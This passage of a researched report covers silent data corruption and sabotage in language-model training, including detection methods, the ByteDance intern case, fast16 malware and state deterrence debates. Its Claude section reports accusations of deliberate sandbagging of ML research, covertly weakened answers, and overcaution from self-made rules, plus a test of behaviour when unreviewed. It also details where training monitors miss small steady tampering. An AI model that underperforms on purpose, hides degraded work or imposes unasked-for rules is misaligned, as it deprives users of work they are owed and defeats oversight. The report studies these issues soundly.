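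The size of the output therefore gives little warning of a fault in a query or key. Xia and colleagues measured this directly by following the errors through the later layers, but their explanation of why the damage lasts is more of an inference. In their account, the model computes its gradient as if no fault had caused it to attend to the wrong words. The update then moves the weights in a wrong but plausible direction, and later updates start from those altered weights.

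Errors in the normalization steps, which rescale the numbers between layers, were an exception to this pattern because they caused both large jumps and lasting damage. But the result for queries and keys held when the researchers tested another layer, and when they cut the fault rate to a tenth, or about one faulty step per run. The same amount of damage can therefore leave more or less evidence, depending on where the error enters the model.

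The standard for lasting damage was also very strict. The clean SmolLM2 runs all continued from the same checkpoint, so their final losses differed by at most 0.00046 nats. For the small language models mentioned earlier, the standard deviation between random seeds was about 0.0036 nats, roughly eight times as large. An owner could notice a final deviation smaller than that only by repeating the same run, not by comparing it with a run from another seed.

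### Recomputing the latest step

An owner who notices a suspicious training step immediately can rerun it. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) developed a test for such steps in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* by flipping bits inside a graphics processor's matrix multiplications.

Only bit flips in the exponent measurably changed the final loss. Errors in the forward pass, which computes the model's answers, sometimes caused a brief jump in the loss or pushed attention scores far above their normal range. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, did much more harm. The gradient's length normally stayed near 2, but in some runs it rose to between 100 and $10^{19}$.

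Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass hardly affected the final loss, whereas Xia and colleagues found that some caused lasting damage. The results are compatible because Altenbernd's team corrupted far fewer values at a time and compared its runs against a seed-to-seed variation of 0.006 nats, more than ten times the threshold Xia's team used.

Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, prevented much of the harm, but it also made the program discard a whole batch when an error made the gradient's length infinite. Clipping multiplies an overlong gradient by the limit divided by its length, so an infinite length makes the multiplier zero. The optimizer then updates the model using only past gradients. In a distributed run, one faulty chip could waste a step's work by thousands of others.

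Faults also did more damage when they occurred more often, because the model recovered between rare faults but not between frequent ones. In a model with 60 million weights trained for 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 without faults, 4.30 with a fault at one step in 1,000, 4.33 at one in 100, 4.77 at one in ten, and 7.38 with a fault at every step.

The test tracks the size of the optimizer's updates rather than the gradient, because only the updates change the model. Let $R_t$ be the typical size of the update at step $t$ in whichever group of weights moves most. The program measures how far $R_t$ normally changes from one step to the next during an early stretch of training, and calls that average $\mu$. It flags a step if

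$$|R_t - R_{t-1}| > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}$$

where $\Delta G_t$ is the rise in the gradient's length since the previous step and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. At the chosen value of $\alpha = 0.05$, a rise of 1 in the gradient's length means that the update size must change by more than 20 times its usual amount. A rise of 100 lowers the requirement to twice the usual amount. The program also flags any step with an infinite or invalid gradient, and it recomputes every step that it flags.

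Altenbernd and colleagues tested this over 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps that lasted for one to five steps.

| Model size | Loss without faults | With faults | With faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without recomputation, each fault set training back about 30 to 40 steps. Detection added about 1% to training time, and recomputing one step takes far less work than returning to a checkpoint. However, the test was favourable because the researchers chose faults that caused large jumps and switched the fault off during each recomputation. This alarm wouldn't catch a small, steady push, which would barely change $R_t$ from one step to the next. If the push began in the early stretch, it would already be part of the baseline.

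Xia and colleagues' program protects training with two checks and repeats a step if either fails. It computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results, because checking the size of the output wouldn't reveal an error there. For other parts of the forward pass, it compares how much each worker's numbers grow across a layer with the median for the other workers.

The third part protects the gradients. Most gradient entries are tiny, so a flipped exponent bit can enlarge them enormously, as with the weights described earlier. The program multiplies the loss by $2^{15}$ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by $2^{15}$ afterwards. For a gradient entry of about one millionth ($2^{-20}$), this scaling changes one of the exponent bits from 0 to 1 during the backward pass. Flipping that bit then divides the entry by 65,536 instead of multiplying it by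 that amount, which does little harm.

The next table compares methods on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, trained from scratch. This test was harsher, with a fault at nearly every step.

| Protection | Added training time | Extra final loss, 10 corrupted values per fault | Extra final loss, 100,000 corrupted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0172 nats | Training collapsed |
| Alarm on loss spikes | Almost none | 0.0172 | 0.115 |
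| Alarm on update size | 12.1% | 0.0108 | 0.0054 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% | About 0 | 0.0006 |

The loss alarm prevented a collapse under heavy corruption, but under light corruption the damage was exactly the same with the alarm as without it. That damage, an extra 0.0172 nats, is nearly five times the spread between seeds mentioned above, so comparison with an honest run would have revealed it. On a second model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights, TrainSDC added 6.76% to training time.

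TrainSDC's alarms caught every error in the queries and keys, but with ten corrupted values they missed more than half of the forward faults overall. The final loss stayed normal mainly because of gradient scaling, which on its own cut the extra loss from 0.0172 to 0.0003. The winning method's designers made the comparison themselves. They measured 12.1% for the update-size alarm, far above the roughly 1% that Altenbernd and colleagues reported for their own version.

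Both teams relied on artificial errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) criticises software tools of this kind for injecting hypothetical error patterns, and instead simulates faults in the logic gates of a data-centre graphics processor. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that most earlier work studied one-off errors, while evidence from production points to permanent defects that cause errors intermittently. Recomputing on the same chip can miss such a defect, because the check passes if the chip makes the same error twice. Repeating the computation on another machine is safer.

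### How often faults occur and how long they take to find

The first public figures came from the companies that train the largest models. As Ma and colleagues recount, Google estimated that silent corruption affected the training of Gemini, its 2023 model family, every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions to such corruption during the 54 days of Llama 3 training mentioned earlier, an average of one every nine days. These were about 1.4% of the run's hardware failures.

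Counts of interruptions leave out faults that don't stop a job. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running a detector called AEGIS at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours. AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty processors, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. The rate was one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, so a job on 10,000 processors would have one about every eight days. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second as engineers removed faulty processors.

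The AEGIS detector added only 0.86% to training time, partly because it uses work that training already repeats. To save memory, a training program often discards intermediate results and computes them again for the backward pass, so the detector can compare fingerprints of the two versions. It also samples matrix multiplications and checks them with sums. If $C = AB$, the row sums of $C$ must equal $A$ multiplied by the row sums of $B$.

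Ma and colleagues had tried such sums without success. When Lei and colleagues added up the ordinary 16-bit results, rounding hid all but the largest errors. By adding up the 32-bit numbers that the processor holds before rounding, they could detect errors about 10,000 times smaller.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective processors from ByteDance's clusters. It also measures how well different checks find such defects, using both records of real incidents and injected faults.

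| Check | Real defects found | Injected faults found | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware test tools | 30% | – | – |
| Loss and gradient length | 25% | 16% (loss), 17% (gradient) | 127 and 109 steps |
| Limits on the optimizer's running averages | 50% | 33% | 25 steps |
| SDCHunter (replay of the same training work) | 100% | 91% | 3 steps |

The monitors that most owners already have therefore found a quarter of the real defects, and they took more than 100 steps to detect injected faults. Backups can easily cover a delay of that length. The larger problem is the faults that these monitors never report. The 100% in the last row counts only confirmed defects, so it excludes any that every method missed.

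In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of all intermediate values by 1% or 10%. The loss differed by less than 5% at first, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

Testing machines in advance is also unreliable. In the AEGIS study, hours of vendor diagnostics found only two of eight machines known to be faulty. Lei and colleagues compare this with the roughly 70% that Wan and colleagues reported, and suggest that earlier screening had already removed the easy cases. Many defects produce errors only in certain operations and for certain numbers. On one bad processor, the AEGIS team trained a small model 50 times with identical settings, and the loss differed only once.

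Passing a test does not protect the owner for long. A quarter of the confirmed defects at ByteDance appeared before the machines went into service, another quarter within two months, and about 40% after roughly a year. Temperatures, clock speeds and counts of memory errors looked normal.

When a fault shows, engineers usually blame the software first. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which ten runs started from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two but not in the third or fourth, then spiked again in later runs at different steps. In another case, a corrupted count crashed the program at a later, correct line of code. Engineers could spend days or weeks looking for a software bug that didn't exist. Meanwhile, the run keeps saving checkpoints, and Zheng and colleagues estimate that ten or more may contain the damage if a fault becomes visible only once in 10,000 steps.

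Replaying the same work on different groups of machines shortens the search for a faulty one. In the method that Lei and colleagues attribute to ByteRobust, engineers divide the machines into groups in two different ways, like the rows and columns of a grid, and repeat the same work in each group. The faulty machine is where the bad row crosses the bad column. SDCHunter, Zheng and colleagues' system, splits the cluster into two halves that process the same data, and compares fingerprints of the numbers that pass between machines. It usually finds the suspicious group in fewer than 100 steps. The job can resume without that group within an hour, and engineers then identify the exact processor in less than another hour. By mid-2026 the system had found 40 defective processors.

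This works only if healthy machines produce results that are identical to the last bit. ByteDance fixes the random seeds, the order of additions and the routes of messages during both normal training and replay, and Zheng and colleagues measured that this changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. An owner who trains this way can also replay segments and require an exact match.

These tools can also catch some software faults. AEGIS once raised an alarm because a bug in the training program overwrote memory it shouldn't have touched, which changed the result of a repeated calculation. Malicious code that corrupted results erratically could set off the same alarm, but code that corrupted them the same way every time would pass, as it would in any replay that loads the same software.

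## Reported sabotage and the debate over sabotage between states

Evidence of deliberate sabotage is poorer than evidence of hardware faults, where engineers can take a faulty processor out of service and measure its errors. Most of it comes from lawsuits, leaked files and accusations on social media, and the accused usually deny the sabotage.

### The ByteDance intern

In the best-known case of reported sabotage in AI training, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024. The company confirmed the dismissal in October, after posts about it had spread on Chinese social media. ByteDance said that the intern had "maliciously interfered" with training tasks, but that this hadn't affected its commercial projects, its online business or its large models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*). According to TechNode (2024), the affected research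 project belonged to the team that develops the company's commercial technology.

ByteDance gave more detail in an internal notice of 5 November, alleging that the intern had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt training, out of frustration over how the team shared its resources (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*). The company sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, and a Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November. An unnamed source told a Chinese newspaper that the intern had repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation (Chen, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*). The English-language press does not appear to have reported a verdict, so the allegations remain unproven.

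The more dramatic details come from anonymous posts rather than from the company. The posters described altered parameters on a group of GPUs, losses of up to $10 million, and meetings about the damage at which the intern pretended to know nothing. ByteDance called the rumours of 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", and the $1.1 million it sued for does suggest something smaller. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, that sum pays for 550,000 GPU-hours, which is less than three days on 8,000 GPUs, or two months on about 375. This is only a rough guide, since a damages claim may also cover staff time.

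Mo and Goh, reporting for Reuters, describe the alleged method only as code manipulation and unauthorized modifications. ByteDance complained of disrupted training and wasted resources, which fits destructive tampering better than stealthy tampering. Altered parameters could fit either kind, since a large change to the learning rate makes a run diverge, while a small one may only make the final model perform slightly worse.

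If the insider attended the meetings, this would have hidden the cause of the damage, though the damage stayed visible. An insider who hears which explanations colleagues are considering can work around the next repair, so the failures can continue until they do more harm than a single stealthy attack would.

If the posts are accurate, this intern had a grievance but still wanted to avoid discovery. The denials don't settle the matter, because an innocent person would have made them too.

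### Malware that falsified calculations

In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a piece of sabotage malware that altered high-precision calculation software while it was running, so that it gave wrong results. The research team's report, SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), dates the core of the malware to 2005, some years before Stuxnet, the worm that attacked uranium centrifuges in Iran. Fast16 did not target machine learning.

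According to Security Affairs' *Fast16*, the most likely targets include a Chinese program for designing buildings, a program that models coastal waters, and LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. SentinelOne's researchers inferred these targets by matching patterns in the software. They couldn't identify every target or establish what the sabotage was meant to achieve.

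An independent analysis, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), reconstructs how the malware changed a simulation. The malware waited until the simulation had passed a certain point and tracked the highest value that one quantity had reached. From that peak it calculated two thresholds, which then stayed fixed. It left values below the lower threshold alone, changed values between the two linearly, and replaced any value above the upper threshold with one the attacker had chosen in advance.

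This design would have made the tampering hard to notice. A short trial calculation might end before the malware became active, and a full one would begin with correct numbers. Repeating the calculation at a different numerical precision wouldn't have exposed the tampering either, because the malware handled both common precisions, with slightly different settings for each. The analyst guesses that it falsified the calculated behaviour of a material under load, so that engineers would believe a part was stronger than it was. No solid evidence supports this guess or shows that the malware ever caused a physical failure.

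Fast16 also spread by itself. Its discoverers, Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, concluded that the attackers wanted "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility" (The Hacker News, 2026). An engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on a colleague's computer would have got the same wrong answer and trusted it more.

Suppose that nine in ten machines at a site are infected, and an engineer repeats an infected machine's calculation on three others chosen at random. The chance that at least one gives a different result is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%. Even then, usually only one differs, and the engineer may well conclude that this machine is faulty. Majority voting among machines, like robust aggregation, works only while the corrupted machines are a minority. Repeating the calculation once on a clean machine outside the site would expose the sabotage, provided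 that the engineer trusted that machine over all the others.

Replay checks on a training run have the same weakness if every machine loads the same malicious library, and the attacker may not even need a worm to spread it. The victims of fast16 could at least build the part and test it, whereas a model's owner has no true accuracy to look up for comparison.

Nobody has proved who wrote fast16. The name appears in files leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, on a list of software that its operators were to leave alone. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* says only that the United States may have developed it. The list suggests that the NSA knew of the program, but fast16 might have belonged to an ally.

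### Accusations against a coding assistant

In November 2026, users accused Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, of quietly spoiling their machine learning work. Pearl (2026) recounts in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* that the developer Pietro Schirano wrote that Claude models would try to sabotage such research "at every stage". Many users in an online discussion reported the same experience.

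KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes another developer, who compared a model that Claude had looked after for 24,000 training steps with one that Gemini Neon, a Google model, had trained for only 4,000. He also had Gemini audit his other projects, and it reported "active decisions" to slow down his tools. Neither piece of evidence is strong. Two assistants that set up training independently may choose different data, learning rates and model designs, any of which could explain the gap between the models. An audit can show that code is slow, but not why somebody wrote it that way, and a model asked to look for sabotage may be too ready to find it.

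Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which the model becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. He also said that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use, but that it had limited some AI research skills when training one recent version, Fable 5.2. These included writing kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. A user who gets a slow kernel from that version therefore can't tell from the code alone whether the cause is a deliberate limit, an ordinary mistake or excessive caution.

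The suspicion had a basis in Anthropic's admission that Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, had safeguards that weakened its answers to requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, Anthropic decided to make the safeguards visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff".

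The June safeguards could have weakened models that other people were building with Claude's help, though this was not tampering with a training run in the sense used so far. They would have been hard to find from outside. At a rate of 0.03%, a tester sending randomly chosen requests would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering the safeguards once, and the weaker answer would have come without a notice. AI researchers would have triggered them far more often. The public learned of the safeguards because Anthropic described them in a 319-page document it published with the model.

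Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company called Keeper, made two further accusations in November. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that he published a code change, co-authored by Claude, that removed users' stated preferences about skin tone. According to his timeline, Claude left skin tone out of a summary for the company's leaders. Anyone can examine the code change, even if they disagree about the reason for it. He also claimed that Claude had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ, but had not released the logs behind that claim. A model that performs worse than expected is much weaker evidence than a rule written into the code.

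The only controlled test so far is preliminary. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (Du, 2026) tested Claude Code on the same tasks with three different descriptions. One group of runs got only the task. A second was told that the code would help train a new model, and a third was also told that no human would review it. One task was to speed up GPU kernels. A kernel counted as a success if it compiled, gave correct results and ran faster than the original.

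According to unwire.hk's *Claude Code 獲告知程式碼用於訓練新模型 會故意搞破壞？* (2026), the success rate in the first round fell from 92% when the model was given only the task to 69% when it was also told that the code would be used to train a new model and that nobody would check it. The average time rose from 608 to 865 seconds. In a larger rerun, the gap in success rates narrowed and was no longer statistically conclusive. The order of the groups also changed, with the model now doing worse when told only about the training use than when also told that nobody would check. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model misbehaves when it thinks nobody is looking.

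The other task was to find a bug planted in nanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Claude fixed it in all 81 runs, though it took 19% more turns with both additions than with neither. Du suggests that Claude may have spent the extra effort checking its work, but does not determine the cause.

These tests could reveal a large drop in quality but not a small one. Distinguishing a success rate of 92% from one of 69% takes about 34 attempts per group, assuming the same 5% false alarm rate and 80% chance of detection used earlier for comparing training runs. Distinguishing 92% from 90% takes about 2,500 per group. If the 81 bug-fixing runs were divided evenly, each group had 27, and 27 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor rules out a slight, deliberate weakening.

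### What the known cases leave out

Counting known cases would misrepresent how often each kind of sabotage occurs, because a successful stealthy attack goes unreported. Suppose attackers choose stealthy and destructive tampering equally often, and victims discover 5% of the stealthy attacks and 90% of the destructive ones. The public record would then contain 18 destructive cases for every stealthy one. The record would look the same if stealthy attacks were rare and easy to discover.

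How cases come to light also matters. The damage at ByteDance was serious enough for the company to investigate. Fast16 became public about 21 years after its creation. Tom's Hardware reports that its discoverers were searching for early malware built around a particular scripting language, so its exposure did not depend on a victim noticing a wrong result. A key file had been on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, for nearly a decade. A comparable attack on a 2024 training run would become public in 2045 if it took as long to surface.

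A disappointed user may mistake an ordinary error for sabotage, and a company may prefer to blame a saboteur for its own bad engineering. Companies also have reasons to keep real attacks quiet. The known cases therefore show that certain methods are possible, but not how common sabotage is or which kind attackers prefer.

### Sabotage as a threat between states

Some strategists think governments could use the threat of sabotage to restrain one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of an AI far more capable than people, and that the others would disable the project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

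Hendrycks and his co-authors describe steps of increasing force. A state begins with spying. It may then recruit insiders or send hackers to degrade a training run quietly, so that the finished model performs worse than expected. If that isn't enough, it can openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that bomb the data centre itself. The steps differ in what the target would notice and what it could recover.

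| Form of sabotage | What the target notices | What the target can recover | Value as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet degradation of training | Perhaps a disappointing model | Little, until it finds the cause | None while it stays hidden |
| Cyberattack on cooling or power | An outage | All work up to the last checkpoint | Clear, if the target can rule out an accident |
| Physical attack on a data centre | Destroyed machines | Checkpoints stored elsewhere, but not the machines | Clear, with a high risk of retaliation |

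Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making the consequences clear beforehand. Quietly degrading a rival's models can delay its project, but can't deter it while the sabotage stays hidden, because a government that blames its engineers for a poor model has no reason to change its policy. If fast16 worked, its victims presumably drew the wrong conclusions about their materials and carried on.

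The delay from one hidden attack may be modest. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's loss falls roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the computing power used in training. By that rule, a model whose loss is 1% too high is as good as an untampered one trained with 18% less computing, or about ten days less of a 54-day run. A 1% increase is also about the smallest that an owner could reliably notice if their forecasts were typically off by 0.4%, as Heineman and colleagues' were for bits per byte. To delay a rival by a year, a saboteur would have to spoil many runs, or corrupt the rival's small experiments so that it chooses a bad design.

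The saboteur could reveal the attack afterwards, perhaps in private, to warn the target of what it can do. But the target would then know to look for the way in and close it. A vaguer threat avoids this, and may still make a government fear hidden tampering and distrust all its models. That fear may also lead the government to spend more on replay checks and security, however, which would make the next attack harder.

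Visible attacks do send a signal, but backups limit the damage from those that only stop a run. If the target saves every half hour and takes 71 minutes to restart (the average that ByteDance's engineers needed after invalid values appeared), each crash sets it back by at most 101 minutes. The saboteur would have to crash the run about seven times a day to halve the project's speed. Destroying the machines would cause a much longer delay, but the target could still resume on other processors from a copy of the training state stored elsewhere. The target would also have strong reason to retaliate.

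Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), he argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A state can't be confident that sabotage will stop a rival's AI project. It also has no obvious point at which to attack, because such a project becomes dangerous gradually and largely out of sight, unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable.

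Jason Ross Arnold focuses on the last of these problems in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*. Deterrence of this kind works only if states can tell how advanced their rivals' projects are. Outsiders can see chips and data centres but not a better algorithm, which may let a project advance suddenly on modest hardware. A state might therefore miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project by mistake.

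These objections reinforce each other. Let $G$ be what a state gains by finishing first and $C$ what it loses if a rival sabotages the project. The rival notices the project in time with probability $q$, and its sabotage then works with probability $s$. If staying out of the race is worth zero, the state is better off staying out only when

$$qs > \frac{G}{G+C}$$

In a nuclear stand-off, the loss $C$ is enormous. If it is 100 times the gain, a 1% chance of successful retaliation is enough to deter. If the gain and the loss are equal, the required chance is 50%. A rival that is 70% likely to notice and 70% likely to succeed if it does has a 49% chance overall, which is slightly too low. If the gain is ten times the loss, the required chance is 91%. A government might value sole control of a very powerful AI that highly, and a good backup reduces the loss from many kinds of sabotage.

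Mistaken attacks weaken deterrence further, because a state that may suffer sabotage anyway gains less by holding back. If $f$ is the chance of successful sabotage against a state that has stayed out of the race, the condition becomes

$$(qs - f)\,C > (1-qs)\,G$$

If the gain and loss are equal, a 70% chance of successful sabotage deters a state when there are no mistakes, but not once the mistake rate $f$ passes 40%. The state that suffers a failure can also make a mistake. Large training runs fail every few hours without any attacker, and the accusations against Claude show how readily people see intent in a disappointing result, so a tense government might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

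Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They contend that a state would struggle to hide a project of this size from foreign intelligence services, since it needs huge data centres and many staff, any of whom might talk or have their devices hacked. They also argue that deterrence can work even if the line is somewhat vague, and that governments can clarify it by talking to each other. One candidate for the line is the point at which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, because progress might then become very fast.

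The argument about size is persuasive for projects that depend on enormous amounts of computing, and less so if a better algorithm could replace much of the hardware. A company also can't easily tell a spy from a saboteur, because an agent who can read its internal messages may be able to alter its code as well. If the company locks both out, it reduces both $q$ and $s$, and its rivals can no longer monitor the project or stop it quietly, which leaves them with only visible and violent options.

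The original paper proposes that states make the stand-off safer by explaining in advance which steps they might take, building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and giving each other some means of verifying what their AI projects are doing. These measures all rely on openness. They might make the threat of visible sabotage more credible, but they do not make a hidden attack work as a warning.
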